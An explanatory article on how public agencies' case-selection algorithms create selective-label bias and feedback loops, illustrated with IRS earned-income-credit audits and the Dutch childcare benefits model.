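# Algorithms that choose whom to investigate, and the feedback loops they create

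## How selection algorithms work and what their data leave out

A selection algorithm is any rule, score or model used to choose, or to help officials choose, which people, places or firms a public body will investigate. Tax offices use such algorithms to choose returns for audit, benefit agencies to choose claimants for a check, inspectorates to choose kitchens and workplaces, and police forces to choose streets to patrol. Some are a few rules in a spreadsheet, and others are machine-learning models fitted to thousands of old cases. With all of them, the agency learns the truth mostly about the cases it investigates, so the records it uses to build and evaluate the algorithm come from cases it selected earlier.

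Agencies rank cases because they cannot check them all. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the United States tax authority, audited about 0.54% of returns for tax year 2014, or roughly one in 185, according to Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a model under such limits. If 2% of claims contain an error, a model that flags nobody is right 98% of the time but finds none of the errors. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, a toolkit for checking models for bias, argue that when an agency can act on only k cases, the relevant measure is how many of the top k really have something wrong.

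For a benefit office the work usually runs like this:

1. Officials choose a target, the quantity the model should predict. It might be the amount of money overclaimed, or a "fraud: yes" entry in a case file.
2. Analysts collect past investigations and, for each, a label: the outcome that the investigator recorded, which may differ from the truth.
3. They fit a model that relates what the office knew about each case beforehand to its label.
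4. They run the model on every current claimant. Each gets a risk score, the number by which the office ranks cases.
5. Investigators open the cases at the top of the list, often after a caseworker has looked them over.
6. They write down what they find.
7. Analysts add the new records to the old ones and fit the model again.

The analysts fit the model only to data on people who have been investigated, but then use it to score everyone, including people who have never been investigated.

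### Selective labels

Let X be what the office knows about a case before any investigation, S whether the office selected it (1 if so, 0 if not), and Y the true outcome (1 if something is wrong). To rank its claimants, the office needs P(Y=1 | X), the share of all cases with a given X that have something wrong. From its files, it can estimate P(Y=1 | X, S=1), the share among selected cases with that X. The two are equal if, among cases with the same X, selection was unrelated to Y. This is rarely so, because caseworkers act on a neighbour's letter or an odd phone call, which the database may not record.

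*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this situation in machine learning. Its main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as censoring by earlier decisions and finds it well beyond criminal justice, especially where a decision screens people in or out. Investigations differ from bail in that the more intrusive decision reveals the outcome. A benefit office learns the outcome by investigating, so its records lack outcomes for the people it leaves alone.

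Call workers at the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receive over 15,000 calls a year and decide which of them warrant an investigation. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) studied the hotline's records and pointed out that a model fitted to the investigated calls estimates how likely harm is for a child a worker was already worried about, rather than for any given child.

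Medical researchers encountered the same problem decades earlier and called it verification bias. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trace it to work that includes a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain it with an invented screening programme. A scan covers 500 patients, and 100 have abnormal results. Doctors biopsy 75 of those 100 and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 people with the disease, or 91%. But if the biopsied patients are typical of everyone with the same scan result, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans have the disease, as do about 50 of the 400 with normal scans. The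 scan therefore caught about 67 of 117, or 57%. In the same way, an agency that looks for missed cases only in the files it opened overestimates the share of cases its algorithm catches.

### Two districts with the same error rate

An invented town has two districts, North and South, with 5,000 benefit claimants in each. In both districts 10% of claims contain an error, so each has 500 wrong claims. Last year the benefits office checked 400 people in North and 100 in South, chosen at random within each district. It found 40 errors in North and 10 in South.

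The analysts must now decide how to treat the 9,500 people nobody checked. If "fraud: yes" is a field in a database and everyone without an entry gets a zero, the unchecked people count as clean by default. North then has 40 errors among 5,000 people, or 0.8%, and South has 10 among 5,000, or 0.2%. North looks four times as risky entirely because more people there were checked. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies the medical version, "disparate censorship", in which researchers treat untested patients as healthy. Doctors undertest women for cardiovascular disease, so a model fitted to such data may recommend women for testing less often than men.

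Leaving out the unchecked people gives the correct rate here, 10% in both districts (40 out of 400 in North and 10 out of 100 in South), because the office chose people at random within each district. Suppose instead that in South the office had checked only people about whom a neighbour complained, and that half the complaints were sound. It would have found 50 errors in 100 checks, and South would look five times as risky as North, even though the true rate was still 10% in both. Whether leaving out the unchecked people helps therefore depends on how the office picked its cases, which often nobody recorded.

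The error can even reverse a model's ranking, as Schubert and colleagues showed with three models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs). They fitted the models to patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive heart test, and measured how well each ranked patients on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 among the catheterised patients. Among untested patients they scored between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than chance, though here the researchers had to use serious cardiac events in the next 30 days as a stand-in for missed disease. They explain that a doctor who orders an invasive test despite a normal ECG has usually seen another reason for concern, so a normal ECG goes with more disease in the tested group than elsewhere. The same explanation applies to investigations, since an auditor who opened a tidy tax return may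 well have received a tip.

Some kinds of case have no labels at all, because no official ever picks them. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that no reweighting of the records helps there, and that whatever the model gives for such cases is extrapolation. (Statisticians do have methods for the less extreme situations, at the price of assumptions about how officials chose.)

### The next round of checks

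The town's office can make another 500 checks this year and uses the scores calculated by counting unchecked people as clean. The result depends on how the office uses those scores to choose whom to check.

Suppose the office allocates its checks in proportion to the scores. North's score is four times South's, so North gets 400 checks and South gets 100. The office should expect to find 40 errors in North and 10 in South, the same as last year. Each year, a claimant in North would face an 8% chance of a check and a claimant in South a 2% chance. This could continue for decades, and the office's records would remain consistent with the scores.

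Now suppose the office investigates only the top of the ranking. All 500 checks go to North, where it finds about 50 errors, and it finds none in South because it does not look there. The running totals are now 90 errors in North and 10 in South, so North's apparent risk has risen from four times South's to nine times. A year later the totals are 140 and 10, and South still has its 500 wrong claims.

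The proportional rule keeps its split steady only because the two true rates are equal. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) that, in a simple model of police patrols, if one area has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%, proportional allocation eventually sends every patrol to the second.

Calculating error rates from only the checked cases does not remove the danger either. Both districts then score 10%, each gets 250 checks, and the old skew is gone after one round. But 100 checks is a small sample, and the office could easily have found 7 errors in South instead of 10. Under the top-only rule, it would then send every check to North, where the rate was 10%, and never revisit South's 7%. If it had found 13 errors in South, it would have sent its checks there and soon learned that 13% was too high. Further checks therefore tend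 to correct overestimates, while underestimates can last indefinitely.

### When a feedback loop exists

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's own selections become the data that train or evaluate it. According to *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), a loop through the training data exists if a case joins the dataset only when the system's decision went a certain way. Refitting the model, however often, does not create this loop if cases join the dataset regardless of the decision.

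Showing that a system has a feedback loop requires establishing that its own selections went back into its data. An office that fits a model once to old paper files and never refits it has selective labels but no training loop. Retraining can also happen without a loop. The IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers for research, and *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) uses that sample for its simulated audit models to avoid selective labels. Analysts could refit a model on such audits every year without its selections affecting the data.

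Where a feedback loop exists, its effect on a disparity can vary. The town's proportional rule preserved an old disparity, while its top-only rule made the disparity grow. Pagan and colleagues find that loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce a bias, as in the 250–250 split above, although people tend to use "feedback loop" only for the growing kind. They also use the term more broadly, for any route by which a decision affects a later stage of the system, including people's behaviour. In one model they discuss, incidents fall where inspectors go and rise where inspectors never go. This counteracts the runaway pattern, at least if the agency hears about the incidents at the neglected sites.

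Evaluation can also create a feedback loop, even if the model is never retrained. Suppose the office in the top-only town reports its hit rate, the share of investigated cases in which something was wrong. It checked 500 people in North and found 50 errors, so its hit rate is 10%. Random checks across the whole town would also have found errors in 10% of cases, so the scores have added nothing. The office cannot detect this without a random comparison group, a set of cases drawn by lot and investigated whatever their score. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes the general problem that the evaluation data come from the same decision system the agency wants to improve. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw the effect in an experiment with partly artificial labels, in which workers had correctly screened out a large block of calls. A model fitted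 to the remaining calls did badly on that block, and the failure showed up only once the test set included it.

### Four sources of disparity

Many gaps between groups arise without a feedback loop. A complaint that "the algorithm is biased" can refer to any of four faults, which need different remedies.

What an algorithm is built to look for can produce a gap even when the data are perfect. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which avoided the problem of selective labels. They simulated algorithms for selecting people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low earners. An algorithm that looks for overclaimed credits selected Black claimants at higher rates than others, while one that looks for all unpaid tax selected them at lower rates from the same returns. Which kind of wrongdoing to pursue is a policy choice that the agency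 can't settle by collecting more data.

Selective labels, the problem in the town with two districts, are a separate fault that random checks do cure. The target may be sensible and every recorded outcome correct, but the data are still distorted by which cases have a recorded outcome.

They do not correct labels that record an investigator's biased judgement. In Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, journalists who examined the city's trial model raise the possibility that caseworkers had wrongly marked non-Dutch applicants as "investigation-worthy" more often than Dutch ones. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers did mislabel applicants in this way, a model that reproduced the labels perfectly would reproduce the prejudice too. Pagan and colleagues note that arrest records pose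 the same problem where police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for a given crime. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) adds that earlier decisions can change the outcome itself as well as its record. A label can also be wrong without any prejudice. When a taxpayer does not answer an audit letter in time, the IRS generally disallows the item, and the file then shows an adjustment whether or not the claim was valid.

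Finally, a model may predict less well for some groups because the office has less useful information about them. Suppose that 12% of a group's claims are wrong and nothing in the database distinguishes them from the correct ones. The best available score for every member is then 12%. If the office investigates everyone who scores above 10%, it investigates the whole group, including people whose claims are correct, but if its cut-off is 15%, it investigates none of them. Elzayn and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that a similar problem adds to the American audit gap, because the IRS's proxies for child custody and parental status may predict less well for some races than for others.

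### Counting wrong flags

People who argue over these systems often cite different error rates. The table shows two invented groups, on the assumption that the agency investigates everyone it flags and always finds the truth.

| | How to work it out | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with something wrong | | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged, something wrong | | 90 | 40 |
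| Flagged, nothing wrong | | 60 | 40 |
| Hit rate | flagged with something wrong ÷ all flagged | 60% | 50% |
| False discovery rate | flagged with nothing wrong ÷ all flagged | 40% | 50% |
| False positive rate | flagged with nothing wrong ÷ everyone with nothing wrong | 7.5% | 4.4% |
| False positive share | flagged with nothing wrong ÷ everyone in the group | 6% | 4% |

The false discovery rate is one minus the hit rate, and by that measure the agency treats Group B worse, because half its flags there are mistaken. By the other two measures it treats Group A worse, since an honest member of Group A is more likely to face an investigation. Both calculations are correct. Lighthouse Reports found the same split in Amsterdam, where Dutch applicants had the higher false discovery rate and non-Dutch applicants had the higher false positive rate and false positive share. When the true rate of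 wrongdoing differs between groups, an agency that closes the gap on one measure will generally open a gap on another. Saleiro and colleagues advise agencies to watch the false discovery rate, the false positive rate or both when their interventions can hurt people, but those two measures can still conflict, as they did in Amsterdam.

The measures also require different data. An agency can calculate the hit rate, the false discovery rate and the false positive share from its own investigations and a headcount. The false positive rate requires the number of people with nothing wrong, which in the invented table is 800 in Group A and 900 in Group B. A real agency has to estimate that number because it hasn't investigated most of those people. This matters little when errors are rare, because nearly everyone has nothing wrong and the false positive share is close to the false positive rate.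 In Group A, where 20% of people have errors, the share is a fifth lower than the rate.

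## Income tax audits in the United States

The IRS runs random audits for research through its National Research Program (NRP). Between 2010 and 2014 it ran roughly 13,500 to 15,500 of them a year, and examiners went through each return almost line by line. The sample is stratified, meaning the IRS selects some kinds of return more often than others and then weights the results to represent all taxpayers.

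Research audits were only about 2% of the audits for tax year 2014. The rest were operational audits, which the IRS opens because something about a return suggests a problem. The IRS keeps most of its selection methods confidential, but the outline is public. Some audit programmes rank returns by everything that might be wrong with them. One long-standing ranking, the Discriminant Index Function (DIF), depends on NRP audits, according to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS. Other programmes look for only one kind of error, and the largest of these concerns tax credits.

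### The Earned Income Tax Credit and its audits

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) pays about 31 million low- and middle-income working households some $64 billion a year. It is refundable, so a family whose credit exceeds its tax bill receives the difference as a payment. In 2014 the maximum was $496 for a worker without children and $6,143 for one with three or more. A child counts only if they are related to the claimant in one of several listed ways and live with them for more than half the year. The government estimates that about a quarter of the money is paid improperly, and many observers blame the complexity of the rules.

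In recent years, 40% or more of the IRS's audits of individuals have been of returns that claim the earned income tax credit. Elzayn and colleagues trace this to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans and the Clinton administration preserved the credit's funding in exchange for tougher enforcement. The IRS conducts 94% of these audits by mail, and about two-thirds begin before it has paid the refund, so those families wait for their money during the audit.

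The IRS picks about three-quarters of them with a system called the Dependent Database. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, described how it worked until 2024 in GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024):

1. A set of rules compares each return with outside records, chiefly a federal register of child support and custody orders and a Social Security file that links children to their birth parents. A contradiction flags the return.
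2. A second model gives each flagged return a risk score. It contains 44 rules that predict a change to the return, each with a confidence value, and the score depends on which of them the return triggers.
3. The IRS ranks the returns by score and audits from the top until it has filled its planned workload.

GAO found faults in both stages. The scoring formula could give a return a lower score than another that had triggered only some of the same rules. The IRS also kept using the custody register to choose whom to audit, although in 2011 it had judged the register too unreliable to justify denying credits without an audit.

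### Estimating race from names and addresses

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so to compare audit rates, Elzayn and colleagues used each taxpayer's first name, surname and census block group (a neighbourhood of 600 to 3,000 people) to estimate the probability that they were Black. The method starts from the share of Black people in the population and adjusts it with Bayes' rule. Suppose that share is 12%, and that a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, their surname three times as common and their address four times as common. The odds rise from 12:88 by a factor of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, which gives a probability of about 77%. Multiplying the factors assumes that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably false, but a version that used only addresses gave similar results.

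Probabilities can still mislead when someone compares audit rates with them. Take two invented neighbourhoods of 10,000 taxpayers each, one 80% Black and the other 20% Black. The IRS audits 3.6% of Black residents and 1.6% of others in the first, and 3% and 1% in the second. Across both, it audits 3.48% of Black taxpayers and 1.12% of others, a true gap of 2.36 percentage points. A researcher who knows only the neighbourhoods' make-up sees 320 audits in the first and 140 in the second, and can estimate the gap in two ways:

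- **Weighting.** Count each resident of the first neighbourhood as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of another, and the reverse in the second. The audit rates come out at 2.84% and 1.76%, a gap of 1.08 points. This is too small because it credits some of the audits of Black residents to their neighbours.
- **Fitting a line.** The audit rate rises from 1.4% to 3.2% as the probability of being Black rises from 20% to 80%. Extended from 0% to 100%, the line gives a gap of 3 points. This is too large because it attributes to race the extra audits that everyone in the first neighbourhood faces.

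The true gap lies between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues proved when this holds in general. Let A be 1 for an audited taxpayer, B be 1 for a Black taxpayer, b be the estimated probability that B is 1, and D be the true gap. With large samples:

weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(A, B | b)] / Var(B)

line estimate = D + E[Cov(A, b | B)] / Var(b)

The first covariance is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, it audits those with higher estimated probabilities more often. When both are positive, the weighted estimate is a lower bound and the line estimate is an upper bound. The researchers tested this with about 2.5 million taxpayers whom they matched to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both covariances were positive for all taxpayers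 combined and for EITC claimants. The researchers could not establish the sign of the second covariance for people who did not claim the EITC, so the upper bound is less secure for that group.

### The size of the gap

The researchers applied both methods to about 148 million returns for 2014 and the 780,000 operational audits that followed. The audit rate for Black taxpayers was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points higher than the rate for other taxpayers, or between 2.9 and 4.7 times as high. By the weighted estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of other taxpayers. Results for four other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

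In the researchers' main calculation, 70% to 73% of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers comes from a difference among people who claim the earned income tax credit (EITC). The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. The weighted estimates of the two rates were 3.00% and 1.04%. Among unmarried men who claimed children, the rate was more than 4 percentage points higher for Black men than for other men. Another 20% to 21% of the gap arises because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other people.

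The racial gap in audit rates is unlikely to come from officials treating identical returns differently by race, because the IRS selects EITC returns largely automatically and does not use race as an input. Differences in how much tax people underreport don't explain the gap either. Elzayn and colleagues divided claimants into eleven bands by underreported tax and found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often in every band. The lowest band contains people who had underreported nothing, so the false positive rate was also higher for Black claimants.

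### Simulating other targets

To find out why, the researchers simulated different selection algorithms on the EITC returns in the NRP sample, pooling five years of random audits. Each simulation ranked the returns by some quantity, then selected the top 1.45% of claimants, about the share the IRS actually audited.

The researchers tried ranking returns by two targets, total underreported tax and the amount of overclaimed refundable credits (the EITC and two others). For each target they ran an "oracle", which ranks returns by what the audit found, and a realistic version, which ranks them by a prediction. The predictions came from a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, using information the IRS has before an audit. No agency could run the oracle, but it separates the effect of the target from the effect of imperfect prediction.

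| Ranking | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax on selected returns | Returns with a wrongly claimed child | Returns with underreported business income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – | – | – |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 | 80% | 27% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 | 33% | 31% |
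| Actual underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 | 27% | 86% |
| Predicted underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 | 4% | 84% |

A model that predicts overclaimed credits picks Black claimants at about 2.6 times the rate of other claimants, while a model that predicts all underreported tax picks them at about a quarter of the others' rate.

The reason is that the two targets lead to different mistakes. The people who owe the most unpaid tax have substantial business income but report so little of it that they appear to qualify for the EITC. They are disproportionately non-Black. By the weighted estimate, 0.21% of non-Black claimants are in the top 1% for underreported business income, compared with 0.05% of Black claimants. Targeting only credits gives their returns low priority, because the credit is capped and most of the unpaid tax is ordinary income tax.

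Wrongly claiming a child, by contrast, costs the government mostly in credits. An estimated 27% of Black claimants' returns contain this error, compared with 16% of other claimants' returns. As a partial explanation, Elzayn and colleagues point to lower marriage rates among Black Americans and to a rule that stops people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support that child.

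The IRS's algorithm is confidential, so the simulations can't prove that its target caused the gap, but the evidence is strong. Government documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who do not qualify for credits. The simulated credit model produces a gap of 1.75 points, close to the 1.96 in real audits, and real audits track predicted credit overclaims much more closely than predicted underreported tax. The disparity therefore results largely from the target, which was a policy choice. According to the researchers, Congress does not compel the IRS to put credit overclaims ahead of other errors.

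Changing the target from credits to all underreported tax would also make EITC audits more expensive. An audit costs about $370 in examiners' time if the return has substantial business income and about $23 otherwise. If the IRS kept the number of audits the same, the share of audited returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and the total cost would rise nearly tenfold. The extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS has a limited number of examiners who can do the work, so in the short run it would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns.

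### Errors in predicting overclaimed credits

The target accounts for only part of the gap. If the IRS knew exactly who overclaimed credits and audited those who overclaimed most, the gap would be 1.08 points. Predicting overclaims from the available data raises it to 1.75 points. The additional 0.67 points come from prediction errors that fall more heavily on Black claimants.

One likely source of the gap is the birth records that the IRS uses to check whether a claimed child belongs to the claimant. Fathers' details are missing substantially more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers than for those claimed by others, while mothers' details are missing at about the same rate for both. The records may therefore fail to link an unmarried father to a child who lives with him. Elzayn and colleagues also found uneven errors in the Dependent Database's measure of whether someone has wrongly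 claimed a child. They report evidence, which they call suggestive, that changing the model's inputs could narrow the gap without losing much accuracy.

### The chance of an error or the amount owed

Even if an agency is concerned with all underreported tax, it can predict either the chance that a return is wrong or the amount that the taxpayer owes. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* compared the two approaches across taxpayers of all incomes, using the same NRP audits. A return counted as wrong if it understated the tax by more than $200, and each model picked the top 0.644% of taxpayers, which was the average audit rate for 2010 to 2014.

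| Model | Tax found | False discovery rate | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear model, chance of an error | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest, chance of an error | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest, amount owed | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
| Oracle, amount owed | $29.40 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion |

The simple linear model resembles the IRS's historical method. Replacing it with a random forest made the flags much more accurate but halved the tax found, because the random forest selected people with lower and middle incomes and nobody in the top fifth. In random audits, errors become more common as income rises, but errors on lower-income returns are easier to predict, so those returns rank highest when returns are sorted by certainty of an error. Ranking by the predicted size of the error instead moved audits towards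 high earners and more than tripled the tax found, though more audits found nothing wrong. The gain could be larger in practice, since NRP audits are known to miss some evasion by the rich.

The researchers also tried standard techniques for making a model fairer. When they required the model to give noncompliant people in every income group the same chance of an audit, the amount of unpaid tax found fell from $3.05 billion to $0.69 billion. Changing what the model predicted worked far better than adding fairness constraints to a model that predicted the wrong thing.

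However, the result depends on what audits cost. An audit in the highest-income tenth can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind. When the researchers fixed the budget at $125 million instead of fixing the number of audits, the model that predicted amounts used up the budget after relatively few audits and found $2.2 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for the random forest that predicted errors. If the IRS picked the returns with the highest predicted yield per dollar spent, almost all its audits would fall on people with lower incomes, a pattern similar to its real audits in 2014.

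The difference in audit costs is partly a policy choice. The IRS audits poorer taxpayers by mail, which makes the audits cheap, and counts unanswered audits as errors found, which raises their apparent yield.

### Whether audit results shape later selection

The public record shows one route by which the results of operational audits feed into later selection, and leaves others unclear.

The DIF score is the easiest case, because it depends on NRP audits. TIGTA's *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level* (2019) urged the IRS to use the results of operational audits to improve the score, but the IRS replied that those results were not useful for its current models. Declining also kept the IRS's own audit selections from influencing the score.

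IRS officials told GAO that the Dependent Database's scoring model, in use from 2009 to 2024, came from patterns in historical audit data. GAO's description does not make clear which audits those were, or whether the IRS ever refitted the model to returns that the model itself had picked. Some other parts of the system barely changed, including certain risk scores that differed by sex and dated from 2001.

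GAO did document that past audit results influence planning. Before picking individual returns, the responsible IRS division decides how many audits of each type to do, using a tool based on past results. One of these results is the "no-change rate", the share of audits that end without any change to the return. This should equal the false discovery rate, but unanswered audits also count as changes. Between 25% and 36% of Dependent Database audits from 2017 to 2022 went unanswered, and the IRS's own research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. GAO warned that the IRS could be steering audits towards people who do not answer letters, rather than people who owe money.

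GAO described this feedback loop as a risk but did not measure it. The IRS objected that nonresponse inflates the apparent error rate about as much for Black taxpayers as for others. The simulated credit model, which Elzayn and colleagues fitted only to random audits, still produced a gap of 1.75 percentage points, compared with the observed 1.96. Most of the gap among EITC claimants can therefore be explained without a feedback loop. A loop could still have affected how many EITC audits the IRS planned, which the simulations held fixed.

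### The IRS's response since 2023

IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel acknowledged the racial disparity in May 2023, four months after the first version of the study appeared. A year later, the IRS said it had taken steps to address the disparity and was examining more wealthy people and large companies (Fortune, 2024).

The largest change was in the number of audits. The division that handles most EITC cases started 183,607 EITC audits in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 in 2024, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The division's other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107. With fewer EITC audits, fewer Black taxpayers face one, but a cut alone does not make selection more equal. If the IRS had halved the 2014 audit rates without changing how it picked returns, it would have audited 1.5% of Black claimants and 0.52% of others, so Black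 claimants would still have been audited at 2.9 times the rate of others.

The IRS also changed how it picks returns to audit. In 2024 a new scoring model largely replaced the old one in the Dependent Database. In a pilot, the new model chose mostly different returns and had a lower no-change rate. But GAO noted that many of its audits ended by default because the taxpayer didn't reply or sent too little evidence, so the improvement may be partly illusory. The IRS also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing parents' details. This helped particularly with mothers, but gaps remain for fathers and are still larger for Black and Hispanic fathers than for White fathers. The U.S. Treasury's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) reported that the IRS was also testing healthcare tax forms as a substitute source.

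Two further pilots test machine-learning models. One would replace the Dependent Database's rules. The other, which began in August 2024, selects EITC returns with questionable business expenses, which tests the change of target that Elzayn and colleagues had proposed. The IRS audits these returns by mail to keep costs down. In May 2025 TIGTA found that the IRS had set no goal for reducing the disparity and had not decided how it would use the results. The IRS had made a preliminary estimate of the racial gap under its new scoring model, but declined to report it until most of the audits had closed. It agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

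Its other new models cover a wider range of returns and use almost no past audit results. They look for unusual patterns in the current year's returns. One, which TIGTA examined in a second report that month, recommends three issues for the examiner to check on an individual's return. Another scores mid-sized companies, and a third large partnerships. A fourth, which was still a pilot, would choose which individuals to audit. It found more tax per hour of work but had a higher no-change rate, the same trade-off as in the simulations that ranked taxpayers by the amount owed.

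TIGTA criticised the IRS for having no continuing process to check whether these models beat the methods they replaced, and recommended using the results of closed audits to refine them. It suggested, for example, that a model should stop recommending an issue that consistently yields nothing. The IRS agreed, subject to staffing. Using audit results this way would let the IRS detect a bad model, but it would also create a feedback loop that these models do not now have. If the IRS dropped an issue after some unlucky results, it would not check that issue again unless examiners added it themselves or research audits covered it. TIGTA also proposed tracking the issues that examiners add, which would be a partial safeguard.

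Staff cuts have since made expensive audits harder to do. The IRS lost more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and its audits brought in $3.5 billion less that fiscal year (CBS News, *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*). It hired over 4,000 people in 2026, but its headcount stayed mostly unchanged (Heckman 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). Whatever its models predict, an agency short of trained examiners has a reason to prefer cheap audits by mail, which account for most of the racial gap. The IRS also now has hundreds of uses for AI, and it had not yet assessed the risks of some of them (Cohn 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*).

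The IRS has also piloted AI models that help choose the sample for its NRP research audits. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* reported GAO's finding that the agency had not finished documenting the models. A sample chosen this way can still represent all taxpayers, and researchers have designed ways to use the same audits to collect revenue and estimate errors across the population. Both require that every kind of return have some chance of selection and that the IRS record that probability. Without those records, later researchers could not use the sample to measure disparities as Elzayn and colleagues did.

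## Childcare benefits and welfare checks in the Netherlands

Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. It ordered many of them to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. From 2013 the authority used a machine-learning model to choose which claims to check. The model was trained largely on claims that officials, and later the model, had selected for checks, whereas the IRS can fit its models to random audits. Rotterdam's welfare office trained a model on similar data, and journalists obtained a copy and tested it.

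### The childcare benefits model

Childcare benefit covers between a third and 96% of a family's childcare costs, with the lowest-income families receiving the highest share. The tax authority pays it in advance and calculates the final amount after the year ends. Families then repay any excess, so an error that nobody notices for months can become a large debt. Officials described the model as a way to catch errors before that happened.

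Two official documents explain how the model worked: *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), and *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from the Ministry of Finance (Ministerie van Financiën). From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office ran the model every month on new claims and on changes to existing ones. The model compared each claim with thousands of old claims that caseworkers had judged correct or incorrect, and gave it a score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Caseworkers then checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for. The model was meant to find incorrect claims, whether the cause was fraud or an honest mistake.

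The model used several dozen inputs. Two became notorious, and the others included the type of childcare, the distance from home, the number of children, any benefit debts and whether the applicant had a partner.

One of the model's indicators recorded whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and not having it raised the score. Officials included it partly because a gang had recently used Bulgarian migrants to collect benefits, and partly because staff believed that applicants without Dutch citizenship made more mistakes. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled that this was unlawful and discriminatory. A foreign applicant's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, which the model did not consider, and officials could have used less intrusive information. In December 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other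 misuse of nationality data, the tax news service Nextens reported.

The other input was income. According to the magazine Linda, the ministry confirmed to Dutch journalists that a low income had raised the score at various times since at least March 2016, and that a higher income had lowered it. A disproportionate number of the thousand highest-scoring childcare claims came from people without Dutch citizenship, single parents and families with incomes under €20,000. The ministry attributed this partly to the benefit's design, which gives poorer families more money, but said it could not rule out bias.

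### How the model learned from its own selections

The first training examples were mostly claims that caseworkers had checked by hand. The office later added claims the model had selected and others the office had drawn at random. This created a feedback loop, because the model's selections became part of its training data. The ministry's letter confirms this.

The loop's effect is much less clear. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the citizenship input lost weight over the years because the model received more and more examples of correct claims from people without Dutch citizenship. The office dropped the input from the childcare model in October 2018, when it no longer helped to predict errors. If this account is right, the loop reduced at least one disparity, because repeated checks corrected an overestimate of non-citizens' risk. But better guidance for applicants may also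 have reduced the number of errors, and the model may have drawn some of the same information from other inputs. The office did not document its training runs before March 2016, and a government analysis in 2022 concluded that nobody could reconstruct the model's selections. No one has measured whether the loop widened or narrowed the gaps overall.

The labels could also be wrong. When a caseworker found a possible error, the office asked the family for documents. If the documents did not arrive, or the office lost or misfiled them, it could cut the benefit even if the claim was valid. The IRS similarly counts unanswered audits as errors found.

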